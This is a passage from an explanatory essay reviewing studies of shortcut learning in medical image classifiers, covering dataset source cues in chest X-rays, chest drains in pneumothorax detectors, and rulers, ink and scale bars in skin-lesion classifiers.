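The large public collections of chest X-rays still carry these traces. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from, with nearly perfect accuracy. The collections were MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, and PadChest from Spain.

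They also trained seven types of network on each collection to recognise five diseases and normal X-rays, and tested them on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, so that differences in view could not affect the result. DenseNet161, one of the best networks on familiar data, had an average AUC of 0.944 when trained and tested on PadChest. It scored 0.814 on ChestX-ray14, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR.

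This repeats two of Zech and colleagues' findings, that the source is easy to recognise and that performance often falls on outside data, but not the link between them. Rafferty and Rajan trained each disease model on a single collection, so it could not have learned to use differences in disease rates between collections. The falls must have other causes, which could include visible medical devices, different image processing, and different rules for assigning labels. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the labels disagreed with many of them.

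The results also varied widely between networks. Those trained on MIMIC-CXR had AUCs on PadChest ranging from 0.485 to 0.860, and one network trained on CheXpert did better on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert (0.816). Each combination had only one training run, so the effect of network design is hard to separate from random variation between runs.

Training on these collections together would still reward a model for recognising an image's source. After the researchers prepared the data, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) made up about 10% of the labels in CheXpert but only 0.2% in PadChest. If each label is counted as one image, a model using only which of these two collections an image came from would detect pneumothorax with an AUC of about 0.79.

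### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A hospital's routine can leave traces in its X-rays too. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, about 3% of them labeled as showing a fracture. The researchers tried to predict 20 things from each image. One was the fracture, and five were facts about the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain, and whether the patient had recently fallen. The other 14 were details of the process of care, such as the scanner, the department, the date, the technician, how urgent the order was, and how long the patient waited for the scan.

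All 20 could be predicted better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture. An order's priority isn't visible in a picture of a hip, but if urgent patients tend to go to a particular department with a particular scanner, then traces of the scanner in the image carry information about both priority and fractures.

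The care-process variables predicted fracture better than the X-ray did. A model that used them without the X-ray had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether their image model could recognise fractures when these other variables could not help it. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with the fracture-free image whose patient and care process were most similar. If the paired patients have similar ages, symptoms and paths through the hospital, a model has to use the bone to tell them apart.

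| Variables used to choose the images without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and care-process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A careful researcher might have thought it enough to match on age and sex, but would then have missed the problem almost entirely.

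The researchers also checked whether the matched test was simply too hard, since patients who have fallen and gone to the emergency department may have other injuries, and some fractures do not show on an X-ray. They repeated the procedure with a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so the tests were not equally demanding, but the result shows that a network can recognise hip fractures without relying on the matched variables.

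The difference probably comes from how the two teams built their models. The Adelaide team first trained a network to find the hip joint, then cropped the image around it, keeping a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They also had about twice as many training images, and 12% of these showed a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues, who wanted to compare many models quickly, shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels. They passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it, and reduced the 2,048 resulting features to ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible. They then fitted a simple fracture classifier to those numbers.

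Those ten numbers captured 68% of the variation in the features, but the scanner was the largest source of variation and the best predictor of eight of the ten. A thin crack in a bone changes few pixels and might hardly affect the ten numbers. The classifier had 572 training images with fractures, so training did reward finding them, but the features it received may have contained almost no information about fractures. The classifier looks much like network B in the skin example.

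A capability failure is therefore the most likely explanation, though the researchers did not run the test that would settle it. They could have refitted the classifier on matched images, using all 2,048 features, to see whether any feature carried information about the bone.

There is no good candidate for a wrong goal here either. The fracture model's scores depended on a mixture of patient and care-process variables, and no one showed that they closely tracked any single variable. A different classifier fitted to the same features could identify the scanner perfectly, but that shows only that the features contained this information. The fracture model relied on the circumstances of the scan, but used them less effectively than a model given the care-process variables directly.

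Such reliance can mislead a doctor even when it improves the model's score. A doctor who knows that a patient is old and has just fallen might treat the model's output as independent evidence, although the model may have inferred the same facts from the image. In a simulation, patient variables alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Adding the image model's output as independent evidence raised it to 0.84, but a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

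### COVID-19 detectors and a perfect shortcut

At Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital was a strong clue to the label but left many cases uncertain. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on data in which the source fully determined the label. They took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of people without the disease from another, so a model could use any systematic difference between the collections to predict the label.

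DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models in the same way to find out what the models learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, preprint 2020, final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 images from the NIH collection. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with positive images from several hospitals and negative images from one hospital over a different period.

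The models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. (If performance is counted from chance, an AUC of 0.5, halving a perfect 1.0 would leave 0.75.) Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on familiar data and poorly on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

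The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Complex networks may be especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same problem. The meaning of the label also differed. Images chosen for publication probably show visible disease, while a Spanish patient with a positive laboratory test might have had a normal X-ray. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

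The researchers used *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows drawn on a published image, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

The researchers also trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays resemble the positive ones, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect for COVID-19, but they also added or removed letters and changed the borders of the image. The detectors reliably changed their answers when given the altered images, so the alterations included features that the detectors used. But because many things changed at once, this result doesn't show how much the lungs contributed.

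DeGrave and colleagues tested this more directly by changing one feature of an image at a time. When they swapped the letters marking left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one (5.63 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual images, so they show that the models could respond strongly to such cues but not how often the cues determined the prediction.

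### When a shortcut works at the next hospital too

The half of the performance that remained on outside images may not have come from recognising COVID-19, because some shortcuts work in more than one dataset. For example, if men in both datasets were more likely to have COVID-19, a model that could tell men's X-rays from women's would do better than chance on both without detecting any disease.

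The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. Patient positioning also differed similarly between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from the disease itself, because half of the performance had disappeared on outside data and shortcuts could explain part of the rest, though they did not measure how much. A good score at a second hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned to recognise the disease if both hospitals share the shortcut.

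Janizek called this way of collecting data "worst-case confounding" in an account of the study published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. Techniques for weakening a misleading association generally need some cases that break it, such as COVID-19 images from the source of the negative images, but this dataset had none. DeGrave thought that such models were rarely, if ever, used clinically. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

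Once these models could recognise the source of an image, they didn't need to learn the disease to do well in training. A perfect source detector would have had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar test without using the lungs at all. A network can pick up several cues at once, and the saliency maps suggest that these models may have learned something about the lungs too, but their success on familiar images is not evidence that they did.

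It is also hard to say what alternative task the models performed on outside data. "Tell the two collections apart" describes their outputs very well on familiar images, but that task has no right answer for the Spanish images, which came from neither collection. A model might respond to a letter or to the position of the shoulders, but DeGrave and colleagues did not show that its outputs there solved some specific task nearly perfectly, as Shah and colleagues' definition would require. They also did not retune the models on data without the shortcut. The study provides excellent evidence of shortcuts but leaves open whether the models could have recognised COVID-19.

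### Planting the shortcut on purpose

Researchers who add a shortcut themselves can also remove it. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) stamped small symbols on the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, using a different symbol for each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

In training, 81% of the images had the symbols for the findings that were present, 9% had the symbols for the findings that were absent, and 10% had no symbols. The researchers trained one network on these images and an identical one on the originals. They tested both on 234 X-rays from CheXpert that three radiologists had labelled. They used three versions of the test for each finding: without symbols, with the symbol on every positive image, and with the symbol on every negative image.

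| Network | No symbols | Symbols on positive images | Symbols on negative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Trained with symbols, then retuned on images without them | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |

Both conditions that were hard to establish in the hospital studies are clear here. An AUC of 0.001 means that the network almost always ranked a healthy image with the symbol above a diseased image without it, which made it a nearly perfect detector of symbols. But when there were no symbols, it recognised the findings as well as the network trained without them. It had learned to detect the findings, but its output followed the symbol when the two conflicted.

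This case is much closer to the CoinRun agent than any of the hospital studies are. The network had learned the findings even though the symbols were usually right, probably because it couldn't always rely on them. In the training data, 10% of images had no symbols, so the X-ray itself was the only evidence of what the patient had, and in another 9% the symbols were wrong. The COVID-19 datasets had no comparable exceptions to the difference in source, so one can't assume that the detectors trained on them also learned the findings.

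Palepu and Beam also retuned the network on roughly 2,200 CheXpert training images without symbols, about 1% of the training set. It still followed the symbols almost completely, with an AUC of 0.012 when they were misleading. The researchers concluded that the network could not unlearn the shortcut even with further training on uncorrupted data.

However, the retuning images had no symbols, so they gave the network little training signal to stop relying on them. A network that uses a symbol when there is one and otherwise reads the X-ray would make no more errors on these images than a network that always reads the X-ray. A fairer test would put symbols on the images of sick and healthy patients equally often, as in the skin example.

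Palepu and Beam got better results by training another network, also on images with symbols, to match each X-ray to the text of its radiology report, and then retuning it on the same images without symbols. Its AUC was 0.804 without symbols but still fell to 0.648 when they were misleading. They attribute the improvement to the reports, which contain far more detail than five yes-or-no labels, so the network cannot rely as heavily on the symbols. Their symbols were probably a stronger clue than most of the marks found on real X-rays.

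## What did collapsed-lung detectors learn from chest drains?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can occur spontaneously or follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes severe forms that, if untreated, end in respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse. Doctors may just monitor a small pneumothorax, but for others they insert a chest drain, a tube that passes between the ribs and lets the air out. On an X-ray, the drain is often much easier to see than the faint edge of the lung.

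A drain therefore predicts the label well, but it usually appears only after someone has found the collapse, and a detector is most useful before then. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that X-rays showing a pneumothorax at a Munich university hospital waited an average of 90 minutes for a radiologist's report, although reading one takes a minute or two. Software could shorten the wait by moving urgent images to the front of the queue, but only if it can recognise a collapse that nobody has treated yet.

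### Better scores for treated patients

A radiologist discovered the shortcut while reviewing the mistakes of a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH collection. Many of the collapses it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A hospital or regulator that saw only the overall AUC of 0.87 would have overestimated how well the network worked for untreated patients.

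The researchers found the same pattern with an automatic method. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group.

They reported that 80% of the collapses in the test set had drains, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. If all three AUCs used the same images without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of cases. With 80% drained, that average is 0.91, whereas the reported 0.87 would imply a share nearer 60%. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) also noted that another group's labels showed significantly fewer drains in the NIH collection. The share of drained cases affects how misleading the overall score was, but not the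 gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with new networks. They trained only on CheXpert images, half of them showing a pneumothorax, and tested on both CheXpert and the NIH collection. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. Two data science students had labelled the drains in CheXpert, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the NIH labels. These are the average AUCs after training on 24,000 images.

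| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data improved the scores but left most of the gap. On CheXpert, the difference between the top and bottom rows was 0.104 after training on 4,000 images and 0.080 after training on 24,000.

None of the 300 images without a pneumothorax had a drain, so a model that only detected drains would have scored 1.0 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. The networks scored well below 1.0 with drains and well above 0.5 without them, so they must also have used something else, which could have been the collapse itself or another shortcut.

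### Were the drained collapses easier to see?

A model that ignored drains could still do better on patients who had them, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one is easier to see. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, cite evidence that doctors can safely leave some small collapses undrained, using a limit of 35 mm on a CT scan. But a drain lets the lung expand again, so a patient who has had one for a day may have less air around the lung than an untreated patient. Neither Oakden-Rayner's group nor Jiménez-Sánchez's measured the size of the collapses.

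The size of a collapse does affect detection. In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet on more than 6,000 X-rays of patients lying on their backs (*Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*). Its AUC was 0.722 for collapses with a gap of less than 1 cm between lung and chest wall, and 0.818 for gaps of more than 2 cm.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) reports the Munich counts of collapsed lungs by size and by whether the patient had a drain. Among 1,476 patients' images with a pneumothorax on one side, the collapse measured under 1 cm in 41% of those with a drain and 43% of those without. It measured over 2 cm in about 27% and 30%, respectively. By these rough size bands, the drained collapses were no larger overall, so size is a poor explanation for any advantage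 they gave the network at this hospital. Size might still explain part of the performance gap in the American collections.

### Drains without a collapse

A more decisive test uses patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Their lung may have expanded again, or doctors may have put in the drain to remove fluid. If a model gives these patients high scores, the size of the collapse cannot be the reason.

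The Munich collection had 627 images showing a chest drain but no collapsed lung, which the researchers had labelled by eye. They compared these with images showing a collapsed lung but no drain, so relying on the drain would give the wrong answer in every pair. They also ran the opposite comparison, in which relying on the drain would always give the right answer. Rudolph and colleagues added a separate group of 563 upright X-rays from emergency department patients, none of whom had a drain.

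| Images with a pneumothorax | Images without one | AUC of a perfect drain detector | AUC of CheXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | Without a drain | 1.0 | 0.801 to 0.875 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0 | 0.483 to 0.593 |
| Without a drain (emergency department) | Without a drain | 0.5 | 0.719 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover the three size bands. Even for large collapses, with a gap of more than 2 cm, CheXNet's AUC was 0.875 when the drains were helpful but only 0.550 when they were misleading. The lower score could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (0.495 to 0.605) includes 0.5. The difference between the two scores is strong evidence that CheXNet used drains or something that came with them. Patients with drains tend to be sicker and may have other tubes and electrodes, which the researchers did not label.

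Rueckel and colleagues described CheXNet's ability to tell the two groups apart as completely eliminated when the drains were misleading. That fairly describes its usefulness, but an AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean that it detected nothing in the lungs. If its score had depended only on the drain, reversing which group had drains would have turned an AUC of 0.875 into 0.125. The AUC was instead 0.550, so something else in the images must have pushed the scores towards the right answer about as strongly as the drains pushed them towards the wrong one.

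Olesen and colleagues found a similar effect in another network, using a small set of CheXpert images with drain labels. The network was more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when there was a drain, whether or not the patient actually had a pneumothorax. The drain labels came partly from people without medical training, and the original labellers had thrown out images they couldn't agree on, so the set may have favoured obvious drains.

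The same study connected drains to a difference in performance between the sexes that other researchers had observed but not explained. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The network's AUC differed significantly between men and women in the ordinary test set, but not after the researchers equalised the share of drains. This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though it doesn't prove that the difference had vanished.

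Most tests of the drain shortcut have lacked a separate group of images with a drain but no pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled drains only in images with a pneumothorax, so they could not check whether a drain raised scores in the other images. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks on the NIH data, but they did not separate the negative images by drain either.

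### Newer models, weaker labels

Later studies examined models that learn from X-rays and written reports together. These models place images and text in a shared space, so a user can check whether an X-ray lies closer to a phrase naming a disease or to "Chest No Findings". In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models this way on the NIH collection, without training them further.

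Five of the six models were better at detecting pneumothorax in patients who had drains. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher for these patients on an adjusted precision-recall measure, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset, so its result is weak evidence of resistance to shortcuts.

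In Palepu and Beam's experiment, training a network to match images to radiologists' reports weakened its reliance on planted symbols. This training may help less with chest drains. No report mentioned the symbols, but reports often mention a drain, often in the same sentence as the pneumothorax, so the model learns to notice drains because they help it match images to reports.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its features, some at intermediate layers to see where signs of shortcuts appeared. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without.

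This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two tests are not equivalent. Pedersen and colleagues split the images without a pneumothorax by drain as well, so each group was supposed to contain only patients with drains or only patients without them. A perfect drain detector would therefore have scored 0.5 in both groups. A model that relies heavily on drains could still show a small gap, because the test never compares a patient who has a drain with one who doesn't.

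The drain labels were also unreliable. For images without a pneumothorax, both studies used labels from a network that Sourget and colleagues had trained to find drains. Its training labels came only from patients with a pneumothorax. It marked 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images (46%) as having a drain. In Munich, where all the patients were lying down and many were critically ill, the figure was 13%. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the network seems to have both missed drains and marked drains that weren't there.

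They also found that the classifier was poorly *calibrated*. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the images given a probability of 0.7 show the disease. This classifier was overconfident, though slightly less so for patients with drains. Sourget and colleagues had found all six models miscalibrated, and three of them, including MedCLIP, gave nearly every image a probability close to 0.5. MedCLIP still had a respectable AUC, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks the images. Poor calibration makes individual predictions hard to use, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut. In the MedCLIP study, it also varied with the number of diseased patients in the data.

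### Detectors that rely less on the drain

Marking the location of the collapse in a network's training images seems to help. A 2021 study by Rueckel and colleagues compared prototypes from Siemens Healthineers. Experts had outlined the air around the lung in about half of the pneumothorax images used to train one prototype, and in all of those used to train its successor.

| Prototype | AUC, pneumothorax with a drain | AUC, pneumothorax without a drain |
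|---|---|---|
| About half outlined | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| All outlined | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The second prototype trained on fewer images, yet it did better on both groups, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. Some of the bias remained, especially for collapses under 1 cm. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the second prototype also trained on images from several additional hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images. Those images included patients with drains but no pneumothorax.

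Commercial products have had mixed results, some of them very good. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR on 2,557 X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. It must have recognised collapsed lungs in the second group by something other than a drain.

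Seah and colleagues credited the training labels, which covered 124 findings and included drains as a separate finding. A network trained to label drains and collapses separately has to learn to distinguish them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second version without the extra labels. The company funded the study and employed most of the authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. At least 169 of the imaging studies showed a drain without a pneumothorax, but the researchers did not report how the network's scores for these compared with its scores for untreated collapses.

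Nakamura and colleagues tested a different product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, at a Tokyo hospital. They used CT scans to determine who had a pneumothorax and counted each side of the chest separately. The software detected 34 of 50 collapses with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without (66%). Detection depended far more on the size of the collapse. After adjustment for repeated scans of the same patients, the software detected 97.4% of collapses larger than 35 mm and 44.9% of smaller ones. Most of its 19 false alarms came from folds of skin or damaged lung tissue, and only two came from external medical devices. The study had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect of drains, but it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in CheXNet.

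Buyers cannot assume that other products behave the same way. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a British comparison of nine tools on 394 X-rays, in which the tools detected between 54.3% and 92.5% of collapses. A tool with a low detection rate could be missing small collapses, untreated ones, or both, and the two faults need different fixes.

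### Was the network detecting drains?

Detecting chest drains is as plausible an alternative task as detecting rulers, but CheXNet was far from perfect at it. Its lowest AUC with misleading drains was 0.483, whereas Palepu and Beam's network scored almost 0 when its planted symbols were misleading.

The Munich results allow a rough estimate of how much each cue contributed. The estimate assumes that the drain and the collapse each add a fixed amount to CheXNet's score, and that the scores otherwise vary in a bell curve of the same width in every group. For collapses over 2 cm, the AUCs of 0.875 and 0.550 then imply that the collapse alone would give an AUC of about 0.74 and the drain alone about 0.70, which would make CheXNet mediocre at detecting collapsed lungs and slightly worse at detecting drains. These assumptions are crude, but the estimate for the collapse alone is close to the 0.719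 that CheXNet scored in the emergency department, where there were no drains.

Like the pneumonia model trained at two hospitals, CheXNet seems to have combined a shortcut with other evidence. Its reliance on drains explains why its scores were so misleading for untreated patients, but removing that reliance alone would not have made it good at detecting their collapsed lungs. The combined judgement of three trainee radiologists had an AUC of 0.964 on the same emergency X-rays, so the images contained far more information about the collapse than CheXNet's scores reflected. Only retraining could show whether CheXNet's features held more of that information.

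## Did skin cancer classifiers respond to rulers, ink and coloured patches?

Skin photographs allow a direct test for shortcuts because a ruler beside a mole, unlike a patient's chest drain, is easy to remove for an experiment. Researchers can then compare a classifier's scores for the same lesion with and without the mark. The ruler is the field's best-known example of a shortcut, but it does not seem to have come from a test of this kind.

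### Where the ruler story comes from

Kelly and colleagues presented the ruler case as the finding of a study, and cited the 2017 *Nature* paper by Esteva and others that introduced a well-known skin classifier. The usual source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters about such systems. Three of its five authors had also worked on the *Nature* paper. The reply's abstract describes no experiment, so the ruler effect is best treated as something the developers noticed rather than measured.

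The difference matters because the pattern that Kelly and colleagues describe could appear even in a classifier that ignores rulers. In the imaginary training set of 1,000 photographs, 90 malignant and 45 benign lesions had a ruler. A model that uses only the lesion, and is right 90% of the time, would label about 63% of the pictures with a ruler as malignant, but only 11% of those without one. The rate would be nearly six times as high for pictures with a ruler because a larger share of those lesions were cancerous.

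The developers may have had better evidence than this for their conclusion. But neither Kelly and colleagues' summary nor Shah and colleagues' table, which lists the case as a possible example of a wrong goal, gives the size of the effect.

Rulers are also a weak clue in at least one large collection. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reported rulers in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones in data from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public archive is used in much of the research in this field. A perfect ruler detector would have an AUC of only 0.54 on those images. The *Nature* classifier was trained on different data, where rulers may have been a stronger clue. Still, Kelly and colleagues credit it with accuracy similar to that of board-certified dermatologists, which a model that detected only rulers could not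 match unless rulers followed the diagnosis very closely. It is much more likely that the classifier relied on the lesions themselves and that rulers biased its answers.

### The same lesion with and without ink

Comparing patients with and without a mark always leaves room for another explanation. Lung collapses treated with a drain might have been larger than those without one, and lesions that a doctor chose to measure or mark probably looked more worrying. Paired images show the same lesion with and without the mark, so its size, colour and diagnosis cannot explain a change in the score.

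In 2019, Julia Winkler and other dermatologists tested the effect of surgical ink by comparing images of the same lesions with and without markings. According to Kelly and colleagues, the ink falsely raised a network's melanoma scores and therefore its rate of false alarms. The ink gave no information about the lesions in these paired images, because the same harmless mole appeared with and without it, though ink may be informative in ordinary clinical pictures.

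How the pairs are made affects what they show. If someone photographs a mole, marks it and photographs it again, the ink looks natural, but the lighting or the angle may change too. Adding the mark by computer keeps everything else identical, but the result may not look like a real photograph.

### Scale bars in a product on the market

Winkler, Sies and colleagues took the second approach in a 2021 follow-up, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They tested Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial classifier from the German company FotoFinder that had been trained on more than 150,000 images. Their test set showed 130 lesions (107 ordinary moles and 23 melanomas) through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They made six copies of the set, each with a different manufacturer's scale bar added digitally, bringing the total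 to 910 images.

| Measure | No scale bar | With a scale bar |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | 87.0% | 87.0% to 95.7%, no significant change |
| Moles correctly cleared (specificity) | 87.9% | 0% to 43.9% with four of the six bars |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.520 and 0.848 with two of the bars, no significant fall with the others |

Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly cleared 94 of the 107 harmless moles. Four of the bars each reduced that number to 47 or fewer, and with the worst one the classifier flagged all 107 as suspicious. The study included only 23 melanomas, so it provides much weaker evidence on whether the bars also affected the detection of cancer.

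At least two of the bars reduced specificity by half or more without significantly lowering the AUC. They must have raised the scores of moles and melanomas together, leaving their order largely intact. The classifier could still distinguish melanomas from moles, but the threshold was now too low. If every image had the same bar, a higher threshold would correct much of the error. If only some of a clinic's images had bars, no single threshold would suit them all.

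The bar that reduced the AUC to 0.520 did more damage, since the scores were then almost useless for telling which lesions were melanomas. Without the bar, the same classifier had ranked the same lesions very well. This is more direct evidence than any of the hospital studies offered that a model could do the intended task on the cases it got wrong.

The classifier behaved roughly as if it gave a warning whenever the lesion looked malignant or the scale bar that led to a specificity of 0% was present. Neither "detect cancer" nor "detect scale bars" describes this well. As a rough check, suppose moles and melanomas, with and without this bar, all count equally, as in the balanced test of the imaginary skin classifiers. If a warning is taken to mean "cancer", the classifier is right about 66% to 68% of the time. If it is taken to mean "scale bar", the classifier is right about 72% to 74% of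 the time, because it also gives warnings for most melanomas without the bar.

The study does not establish why the bars had this effect. Those designs may have appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images, which would make them a shortcut. Or the added graphics may have been so unfamiliar that they disrupted the network, which would be closer to a malfunction. The errors were mostly false alarms, as expected if the network had learned to link bars with melanoma, but a network that tended to treat anything odd as suspicious would make the same errors. If the network had learned a general rule that scale bars mean cancer, all six bars should have been harmful, not just some.

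Two further checks could help identify the cause. One is to count how often each design appeared with each diagnosis in the training images. The other is to add meaningless marks of the same size and contrast, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays to see whether the letters had a special effect. The cause makes little difference to a clinic, and Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for such software unless its makers had taken specific measures against the problem.

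### Coloured patches on harmless moles

About half of the benign images in the ISIC archive show a brightly coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant images do. A rule that calls every lesion with a patch benign would never be wrong in this archive. Ink and scale bars led to false alarms, but a model that had learned this rule could miss a melanoma because there was a plaster beside it.

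A classifier that used only the patch would have an AUC of about 0.75, because a malignant image would outrank the half of the benign images that have a patch and tie with the rest.

Rieger and colleagues tried to stop a network from using the patches. They worked with 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, and started with a network already trained on everyday photographs. They kept its early layers fixed and trained only the later, fully connected ones. Normally, training reduces a single quantity, the error in the predictions. They added a second:

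total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error was calculated with contextual decomposition, a technique that splits the network's output into the part that comes from a chosen region of the image and the part that comes from everything else. The chosen region was the patch, and its contribution was supposed to be zero. Any nonzero contribution counted as an error, weighted by λ. The network could therefore lower its total error by basing its answers on something other than the patch.

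The method requires the locations of the patches. Rieger and colleagues used a program to divide each image into segments and select those whose colour differed substantially from what they called typical Caucasian skin. That saved them from marking thousands of images by hand, but the program might also select darker skin as a patch, and the penalty would then train the network to ignore that skin.

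Each network was tested on all the test images and again on only those without a coloured patch. The AUCs were averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Images without patches | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The penalty helped slightly, but so did leaving out the images with patches. An older method, which penalises the network's sensitivity to individual pixels in the patch, lowered the AUC on images without patches to 0.75. Because of memory limits, the researchers ran it with less favourable training settings, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

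The first row is more informative about the kind of failure. A network that had learned only to detect patches would score 0.5 on images without them. This one scored 0.87, almost as high as a network trained without patches. Learning the shortcut therefore took away very little from what else the network learned, which was probably largely the appearance of the lesions.

The scores on all images are of limited use because a high score on images with patches doesn't show that a network used the patches. If half of the benign test images have a patch, the AUC for all images is the average of two others, one for malignant lesions against benign lesions without a patch and one for malignant lesions against benign lesions with a patch. The second must be about 0.99 for the ordinary network and about 0.98 for the network trained without any patches. The network trained without patches had no chance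 to learn that patches mean benign, but it still ranked nearly all of the images with patches correctly. The moles in them may have been easy to recognise as harmless, or the images may have shared some other trace of their origin.

The evidence that the ordinary network used the patches comes from heat maps, which often highlighted them and did so less after training with the penalty. The archive has no malignant lesions with patches, the one case in which the shortcut would give a wrong and dangerous answer. A researcher would have to create such images, for example by pasting patches onto photographs of melanomas, and compare the scores before and after. Until someone does this, the network seems to have real ability with an added bias from the patches, and the size of that bias is unknown.

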